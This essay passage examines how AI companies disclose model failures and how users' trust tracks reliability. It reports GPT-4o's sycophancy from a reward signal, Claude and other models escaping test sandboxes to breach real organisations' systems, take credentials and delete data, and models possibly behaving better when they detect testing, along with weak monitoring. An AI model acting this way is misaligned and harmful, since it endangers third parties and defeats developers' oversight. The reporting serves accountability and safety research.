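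Its questions are also about self-driving vehicles in general, so it can't show whether Cruise's conduct reduced trust in Waymo. Some local officials renewed their criticism of driverless-car companies after news of the settlement, according to Mission Local (2024), but they had already been critics. Waymo's growth isn't a better measure of trust. Cruise's departure left its former passengers with one fewer robotaxi service to choose from, so Waymo could have gained riders even if people trusted robotaxis less.

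## OpenAI and Anthropic: publishing reports on their models' failures

Chatbot users depend heavily on what the company publishes about a faulty model, because most of the evidence is in training records, test results and private conversations that only the company can search. By contrast, regulators could eventually compare Cruise's account of its crash with the company's own video.

Engineers call a published account of a failure a postmortem. It is an unusual form of service recovery because it goes to everyone at once and rarely comes with financial compensation. In a postmortem, a company can admit fault, explain the cause and promise changes. To help users calibrate their trust, the company also needs to identify the cause correctly and tell users which answers to doubt.

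### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, attributing the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin" on his blog (Willison, 2025).

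Three days later, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

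OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the favourable results. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The trial was misleading because users approved of a model that had become a worse adviser. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant has no reason to press thumbs-down, and may trust the model more even though its advice is worse. The same problem matters for any company that judges its recovery from an error by customer satisfaction.

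The second explanation also made OpenAI look worse than the first, because a poor balance of training signals sounds like a technical slip, while overruling testers is a decision that somebody could have made differently. By the logic of Ho's model, that damage to its reputation made the second explanation more credible. The explanation also gave OpenAI something specific to change, and the company promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an opt-in early trial for users, and announcements of even subtle updates, including their known limitations.

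Neither explanation offered users compensation or a way to find out which of their conversations the fault had affected. A user who had made a decision that weekend on ChatGPT's encouragement would have had to read about the fault and work out alone that it might have affected the advice. OpenAI wrote both explanations within eight days of the first release, which was too soon to tell whether the promised changes would prevent another such update.

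### Anthropic's bugs and the suspicion of deliberate cuts

Users were also the first to notice when Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the early complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. The company started investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

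The bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that Anthropic admitted it had failed to notice the problems for too long. The longest-running fault that Willison (2025) quotes from the company's status page affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic published its postmortem on 17 September, about six weeks after that fault began.

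One person can't easily detect a fault of this kind. Suppose an assistant normally gets 10% of answers wrong, and a bug affects 5% of requests and makes half of those answers wrong. The overall error rate rises to 12%. Someone who asks 50 questions can normally expect five wrong answers, and six during the fault, which feels like bad luck. To be reasonably sure of detecting the change, the company would have to check nearly 4,000 answers from before the fault and as many from during it. A company can do that if it checks the right thing, but a single user can't. Many users complaining at once may still reveal the fault.

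Anthropic's dates let a programmer who relied on Claude in late August recheck that work without doubting everything Claude wrote in June. This is an example of what Lee and See call temporal specificity. But most answers during the month those dates covered were unaffected, and a message to the people whose requests had gone wrong would have saved the others from having to check.

In the postmortem, Anthropic also responded to a suspicion about its honesty by stating that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The company admitted a competence violation and denied an integrity violation, the combination that worked best in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. The denial may well be true, but users could not inspect the servers, and a company that had cut quality to save money would also have had reason to deny it.

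InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic was also changing its internal processes to prevent similar faults. But one subscriber on a $200-a-month plan complained that it had offered no credits for a month of poorer service. The Uber results suggest that credits might have kept more subscribers than an explanation alone.

### A first explanation that did not last

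Anthropic noticed the third failure itself, but only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations.

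The models had been doing security exercises that involved breaking into a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

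Staying silent might have preserved more goodwill, as in the food-delivery study, but the victims needed to know that the intruding models had obtained login credentials, which had to be replaced.

Six weeks after the first report, on 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that revised several parts of it.

| Subject | Account of 30 July | Account of 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four, the earliest from January |
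| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment | An operational failure, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Why the models carried on | They mostly took real systems for part of a simulation | Their reasoning favoured that conclusion despite strong evidence against it |
| The newest model, which stopped by itself | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly lucky, since it usually continued the attack in reruns |
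| Harm in the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials taken and a database accessed | User data downloaded in bulk and records deleted |

(Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

The largest change was in how Anthropic explained the incidents. In July, it attributed them mostly to the test setup, which it could correct, but in September it also attributed them to the models' own tendencies, which are harder to correct and can appear in other settings. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these four incidents without making the models less reckless, but a reader of the July account could reasonably have concluded that it would solve the problem.

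Anthropic wrote in September that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had relied on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. That reasoning is weak evidence of why a model acted, for much the same reason as the confessions by the coding agents that deleted databases. Anthropic later reran parts of the most worrying incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence that the surroundings were real was unambiguous.

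Anthropic had meanwhile given Congress the milder explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list of complaints, including one about a letter in which the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back. According to Mowshowitz, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

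Anthropic still did better than Cruise, which decided against correcting a false statement to the press. Anthropic published its correction on its own website and explained what had been wrong with its earlier method. It attributed the weakness of the first account partly to a wish to disclose quickly. That is a fair reason for incomplete analysis, but a company in a hurry can report the dates, the harm and the number of victims, and leave the cause open. Anthropic's July post said that its account might change, but it also offered a conclusion favourable to its models.

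### Whether the behaviour has gone

The fourth incident was older than the other three. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity.

Anthropic also tested its models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overstate how often they would do so on the real internet, or it may understate it, because models sometimes behave better when they suspect a test.

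By then Anthropic had changed its procedures. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, describes stronger isolation for risky tests, software that stops a model when it tries to leave a test environment, and new rules for outside firms that run these tests. These measures should reduce the harm a model can do even if its behaviour does not improve, much as Railway's 48-hour delay reduced the harm from database deletions.

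Anthropic wrote that it was working with the affected organisations to repair the damage, but it did not mention paying them. Those organisations may not have been customers, and Claude's ordinary users lost nothing, so the public reports were mainly a way to regain the trust of people who were worried by the failure but not harmed by it.

Some suspected that the first report doubled as advertising. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst, Chirag Mehta, who jokingly paraphrased the company as boasting that it had three victims. News that a model can break into companies may impress customers who want a capable one. Anthropic's September finding that its models had reasoned badly is harder to see as flattering.

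### Disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Google

Two other large developers soon confirmed similar incidents. CNN (2026) reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express (2026) reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Within about two months, four companies had acknowledged that their models had entered real systems during testing.

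These counts are a poor way to compare the companies. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for incidents, and it found three, then a fourth when it searched again. If one developer searches every record and reports four incidents, while another searches a tenth of its records and reports one, the second may have had ten. Customers who punish the company with the higher count give both companies a reason to search less. Reports would be easier to compare if each company stated how many records it had searched, as Anthropic did, and how many incidents it was likely to have missed.

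Outsiders sometimes find a model's failures. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been using the site to share answers to a research task. OpenAI confirmed the incident. It said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a conventional security breach, and promised to publish a framework.

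The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read both OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion and an outside report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood, an AI safety research group. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he credits OpenAI's report with some good practical measures but complains that it lacks self-reflection, especially about the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the outside report far more alarming. This is one reader's judgment, but the gap he describes is predictable, because engineers can usually write more frankly about a server than about the executives who approve the report.

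### METR's review of Anthropic's safety claims

METR has also examined Anthropic's assurances about the future. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

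Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the company's training or safeguards would prevent one. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

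The agreement that the risk is low should therefore reassure users less than it seems to. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may rise with the next model. Users would have more reason to expect it to stay low if effective safeguards were the cause.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even a reader who weighed everything in the public report correctly would have trusted the monitoring too much.

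Outsiders may also interpret the same behaviour differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but not on why newer models did better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware of being tested, in which case their results would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. A company interpreting the results alone would find the first explanation more comfortable.

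### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed before publication. The veto still matters because readers cannot know about reviews that were never published.

Suppose half of all company safety reports are sound, and a reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. If every review is published, an approval raises a reader's confidence that a report is sound from 50% to about 82%, and a critical review lowers it to about 11%. If companies veto all the critical reviews, an approval is still as informative, but readers of the other reports, most of which are unsound, see no review. If those readers don't know that a review took place, their confidence stays at 50% when it should be about 11%.

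The terms have since changed. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own employees have. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that such close access also raises questions about the evaluators' independence.

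More access has not meant that the public sees more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competing developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

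Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that none of this amounts to real oversight, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline an audit.

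The comparison with an auditor is fair, and it shows that METR cannot demand a record, stop a release or fine a company for a misleading report. But Gyges goes too far in treating the reviews as nearly worthless. The October reviewers told the public that Anthropic's central argument was inadequate, and a reviewer serving the company's interests probably would not have written that. Still, an evaluator whose access depends on the company might not be as blunt about a conclusion that threatened a product launch.

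### What developers must report, and to whom

Most of the reports described here were voluntary, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

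New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Developers will send their reports to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The shorter deadline makes a first report more likely to get the cause wrong. Anthropic took six days to publish after finding its incidents and still had to withdraw its main interpretation. Developers should therefore be allowed to amend their reports, but not to delay them, since officials may need to warn other companies before anyone understands the cause.

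A bigger limitation is what counts as an incident. California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- death or injury resulting from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights, the numbers that make it work
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
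- a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

OpenAI's flattering update and Claude's degraded answers fall outside this list. The security-test intrusions probably do too, because nobody has reported an injury and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. But that last finding comes from the company's own analysis. A developer can only report deception it has recognised, and Anthropic's second reading of its models' behaviour was much less favourable than its first.

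Users will see very little of what companies report. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary of anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027. New York's office will also report annually. An anonymized summary may show that incidents are becoming more common, but it won't help someone decide whether to trust a particular assistant with their files.

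Confidentiality has a purpose, because attackers could use a detailed report to repeat an incident, and companies may write more frankly to an official than to the press. The regulator could still publish the company's name, the date, the model and the kind of task affected, since users could act on those details and attackers would gain little from them.

Duties under state law may also change. Anthropic supported SB 53 but, according to Mowshowitz, later shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

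### No measured effect on users' trust

None of these companies or reviewers measured whether reading about a model's failure changed how much users trusted it or how they relied on it. The only evidence is the reactions of a few people who follow the subject closely. Willison (2025) was "delighted" by OpenAI's second explanation and likened it to a good outage postmortem. He was equally glad of the detail in Anthropic's account of the 2025 bugs, but thought the company's reputation for reliability had suffered (Willison, 2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a contributor to OpenAI's forum said the company's first explanation sidestepped the core concern and complained that there was "no accountability".

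Willison's two reactions to Anthropic are consistent, because a reader can think better of a company's candour and worse of its servers. A single question about trust would not separate these two opinions. Willison is a specialist who reads postmortems for interest, whereas most of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew its update probably never opened either explanation. Even Uber's riders, who got the apology by email, mostly left it unopened.

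OpenAI already gives small groups of users different versions of a model to see which they prefer, so it could test its reports the same way. After a fault, it could send half of the affected users a short notice saying when the fault occurred and what kind of answer it affected, then send the other half the same notice a few weeks later. In the meantime, it could count how often each group checked or acted on the model's answers. If the notice worked, people who received it would recheck the affected answers and rely on the rest as much as before.

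## Experiments on whether trust matches reliability after errors

Most experiments on trust repair measure only whether trust returns. To learn whether the renewed trust is warranted, researchers have to observe whether people accept later answers, some right and some wrong. A user who accepts 90% of an assistant's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones tells them apart fairly well. If an apology raises both figures by ten points, the user relies on the assistant more but is no better at spotting its errors.

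### An assistant that was wrong every time

The clearest evidence comes from a study that did not involve apologies, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants first answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They rated their confidence from 0% to 100% and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again.

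In most conditions the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, by its record in the first four.

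| Experiment | Saw correct answers | Average confidence beforehand | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | not tested |

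In the second experiment, people who got no feedback followed an assistant that had given four wrong answers in a row almost exactly as often as one that had always been right. The first two experiments ran at different times, so the third randomly assigned whether people got feedback. Again, only people who saw the correct answers relied less on the bad assistant than on the good one.

Reliance was also high from the start. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had a track record. Human advisers, who were other participants, persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they see evidence of failure.

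Reliance came closest to chance in the third experiment, among people who were very sure of a correct answer and had watched the assistant fail four times. Still, 21% of them gave up their answer. Jones and colleagues report that this was not significantly above chance (p = 0.067), which they put at only about 3%, but the condition had only about 50 people, and the difference would probably have been significant in a larger group. When a question has two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer, so ideally nobody would have followed this assistant.

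People learned from feedback which assistant to trust, but not which of its answers to trust. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, they accepted 82% of the assistant's false claims and 76% of its true ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

Seeing the assistant give correct answers made people more likely to accept a later error. In the third experiment, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong. Among people who had seen that its first four answers were right, 67% abandoned their own correct answer, compared with 38% of people who had received equally good advice but no feedback.

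These participants had good reason to defer to the assistant. Across the study, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Feedback had just shown these participants that they were wrong on two of four questions they had felt sure about, while the assistant was right on all four. Their trust matched the assistant's record but still led them to accept the error, so calibrated trust in a system as a whole offers little protection against its individual mistakes.

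People were better at resisting false claims when they felt sure of their own answer. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that among participants who had been 90% confident, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People usually ask an assistant about things they don't know, which is where participants were worst at telling true claims from false ones.

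Resisting one false claim did not make people warier of the next. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, people accepted its answer 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% if it was always right. By the fifth conversation, they followed the always-wrong assistant as often as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. People seemed to need someone to confirm the error before they drew that conclusion.

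This is a strong argument for telling users about errors, even if silence preserves more trust, as it did in the food-delivery study. A notice that identifies the wrong answer gives users the same information as the feedback gave these participants.

Participants could not tell from feedback why the assistant had been wrong. In the first experiment, those who had dealt with the worst assistant rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as instructions to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had instructed it to mislead them. A competence violation and an integrity violation can look the same to the user, so someone who knows the cause has to explain the error.

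Calibration is probably harder outside the laboratory, where users do not learn of every error immediately. If an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and its user discovers only two of those errors, the user may think it is 98% reliable when it is 90% reliable. On the other hand, participants earned nothing for accuracy, and might have thought harder with money at stake. They also had only five short conversations in a single session, so the experiments cannot show what people learn about an assistant over months.

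### Chatbots that correct themselves

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared three sources of corrections for a chatbot's errors. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly social chatbot. After some small talk, Drew told them something false, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from Drew itself, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a webpage.

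All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 after the webpage correction. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixes the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. Their design cannot quite show this, because participants rated Drew only at the end. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but least in the one where Drew corrected itself.

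The experiment also ended before participants had to judge another of Drew's claims, so it does not show whether self-correction helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Some comments suggest that the correction raised trust in whatever Drew said. One participant concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", and another now trusted Drew's statements more in general. But Drew had not learned anything, because the correction was part of the experiment's design.

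How much a self-correction should raise trust depends on what share of its errors the chatbot catches. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If it later corrects 15 of them, 80 of the 85 answers it leaves standing are right, or 94%. If it corrects only two, 80 of the remaining 98 are right, or 82%. The two chatbots could word their corrections identically, so a user who sees only one correction cannot tell which kind of chatbot they are using. A deployer that has measured the share of errors its chatbot catches could publish the figure.

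Sen and Lee also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more when Drew delivered the correction (r = 0.38). There was no such link when Dr. Kerry or the webpage delivered it. They recommend building rapport early, so that later corrections have more effect. But they also cite research in which a social bond with a chatbot makes people more susceptible to its misinformation, so rapport may make users more receptive to whatever the chatbot tells them, whether or not it is true.

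### An AI that catches a person's mistake

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the job-interview experiments, studied the reverse case, in which a person made the mistake and an AI caught it. They showed 157 people a simulated session in which a student plans a term's courses with an academic adviser. For some participants, the adviser failed to notice that a chosen course was invalid. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, an AI tool found it when the adviser asked it to check, or the AI flagged it automatically. Every session ended with a valid schedule.

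The error lowered trust in the adviser and willingness to use that adviser again. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the error, and who started the check made no significant difference.

Losing some trust in the adviser is reasonable, but the student also needs to know how far to rely on the adviser and AI together. Suppose an adviser misses 10% of invalid choices and an AI catches 90% of those. Only 1% of invalid choices then reach the student, so the combined service deserves more trust than the adviser alone. Participants' ratings of the adviser and AI as a team showed no clear pattern. That may also be reasonable, since catching one error is little evidence of how many errors an AI misses.

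The experiment could not measure discrimination because the AI was right every time it intervened and participants had no further advice to accept or reject. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using an AI that never failed may have limited how much participants' trust could vary.

The results also don't support the idea that correcting oneself protects trust. Ratings generally fell most on average for advisers who found their own mistake and least for those with automatic AI checks, although the differences were not significant. People may expect a professional to catch such mistakes before advising the client, but they may be pleasantly surprised when a chatbot catches its own.

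### Warmth and the decision to check

Apologies usually come in a friendly tone, which may have its own effects. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Half of the participants used a chatbot with a neutral tone, while the rest received the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

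People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. By the study's estimate, someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 67% of the warm one's. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this effect on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth most likely makes people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and a soothing apology might do the same.

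Trust in chatbots showed the same pattern. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Over all six questions these effects cancelled out, so trust had no detectable link to accuracy. Averaging over the chatbot's right and wrong answers can therefore hide both overreliance and underreliance.

Being able to check the chatbot's answers did not solve the problem, because whether an answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. Eighty-two people visited at least one website that was not an AI tool for every one of the six questions, while 63 people never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Consulting another AI tool predicted better accuracy, but checking more non-AI websites did not, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

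Knowledge of chatbots came closest to helping people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People more familiar with AI terms and tools did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. This is only a correlation, and the experiment did not include any teaching.

### Lowering trust on purpose

De Visser, Peeters and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (2020) that a machine should sometimes try to reduce people's trust in it. They call this trust dampening. A robot might warn that it performs badly in the dark, say that it is unsure, or ask for help. The idea comes from research on couples, which identified ways to repair trust when it is too low and dampen it when it is too high.

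The theory covers four situations, depending on whether the machine expects to let its user down and whether it then does:

- If it expects to fail and fails, its warning has already lowered the user's expectations.
- If it fails without expecting to, only repair is left.
- If it warns of a failure that never comes, it has run itself down for nothing, and repeated false alarms may erode trust.
- If it expects to succeed and does, it need not do anything.

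De Visser and colleagues also propose that a machine lower trust after a lucky guess or a mistake that users have not noticed. The food-delivery study gave the opposite advice, to leave small unnoticed failures alone or mention them neutrally. De Visser and colleagues' list of repair methods includes blaming somebody else and "gas-lighting" (insisting that no error occurred). Their theory assumes that everyone involved is sincere and well-meaning, which users cannot take for granted in a company that wants to keep their business.

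The paper does not test dampening. The nearest test it cites involved a robot that automatically explained its decisions. Teams performed better with the explanations, especially when the robot was not very capable. But trust also rose, so the explanations did not help simply by making people more wary.

General warnings have worked poorly. In an image-classification experiment, people told to stay sceptical and review each piece of an AI's advice performed worse than people given a neutral instruction. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, participants read beforehand that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. In 89% of cases, they still followed the assistant that was always wrong. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is also a general warning.

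A specific warning could work better because it tells users where to be careful. Suppose an assistant answers 80 questions about orders and gets 76 right, but answers 20 about refunds and gets only 4 right. Its overall accuracy is 80%. After a bad experience, users accept 75% of its answers on each subject.

The company could send a soothing apology that raises acceptance of all answers to 95%. Or it could warn users that answers about refunds are often wrong, which in this example lowers acceptance of refund answers to 25% and leaves acceptance of the others at 75%. A fuller notice might also tell users, truthfully, that 95% of answers about orders are right, and so persuade them to accept all answers about orders.

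| Message | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 15 | 20 |
| Soothing apology | 95 | 19 | 4 |
| Warning about refunds | 65 | 7 | 22 |
| Warning about refunds, with the record on orders | 85 | 8 | 3 |

The apology leads users to accept 16 more right answers but also four more errors. The plain warning leads them to accept eight fewer errors but also two fewer right answers. Compared with the apology, the warning therefore results in users accepting 12 fewer errors and 18 fewer right answers. It is the better choice only if acting on a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as ignoring a right one. That is likely here, because a user who ignores a right answer may spend a few minutes looking it up, while one who believes a false refund rule may lose hundreds of dollars.

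The fuller notice does better than the apology in both respects. But a company that judged the messages by how much users trusted the assistant would probably choose the apology, because users accept the most answers after it.

The calculation depends on the company knowing where its system is weak. If it mistakenly warned users about orders, they would reject many good answers and go on believing the bad ones. The acceptance rates are also assumptions, though a company could measure the real ones in a randomised trial.

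### When one failure counts against every AI

A warning about one assistant can also affect how people see other assistants. In 2023, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung published *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 preregistered studies of AI failures in government, with 3,724 participants. People generalized more readily from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are.

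Together with Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's finding that people are more lenient with a brand when an algorithm has made the error, this means the brand may escape some of the blame while other organisations' algorithms lose trust. A company that handles an error badly therefore doesn't bear all the consequences, so it has less reason to handle the next one well.

Generalising from one chatbot's error to another chatbot can be sensible. If two airlines run their chatbots on the same model with similar instructions, an invented refund rule at one is a reason to doubt the other, but it is weak evidence if the systems have little in common. Users seldom know how similar the systems are. After an error, a deployer could tell them whether the fault lay in the model, which other companies may also use, or in its own data and settings.

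Good experiences with one AI may also raise trust in others. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 83% of people followed the adviser in the first conversation. They had never dealt with it before and weren't told it was an AI, although 94% later identified it as one. Those who followed it may have been drawing on their experience with other chatbots.

### Why surveys cannot show calibration

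Public surveys often ask about AI in general, which mixes good and bad systems. For a 2025 report, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In a SmartCustomer survey that Walk-Morris (2026) describes in *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations*, some shoppers regretted following an AI's shopping advice. Most consumers thought AI companies had at least some responsibility for the integrity of the sources behind product recommendations.

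It isn't necessarily a problem if people use AI more than they trust it. Someone who uses an assistant every day and checks the answers that matter may be very well calibrated. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who used chatbots more often also tended to trust them more (r = 0.33). Experience may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may use them more, but neither would show that the trust was deserved.

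Average trust cannot show whether trust matches reliability, because it leaves out the task and how reliable the system is at it. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of questions about orders correctly and 20% of questions about refunds. In one country, everybody half-trusts it on both subjects. In another, half of the people trust it completely and the rest don't trust it at all. In a third, everybody trusts it about orders and distrusts it about refunds. Average trust could be 50% in all three countries, but only people in the third know when to rely on the assistant.

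Changes in trust over time are just as hard to interpret. If trust rises by five points in a year, people may have become more gullible or the systems may have improved. A survey could better measure whether trust matches reliability by asking people what share of an assistant's refund answers they think are right and comparing their estimates with its measured accuracy.

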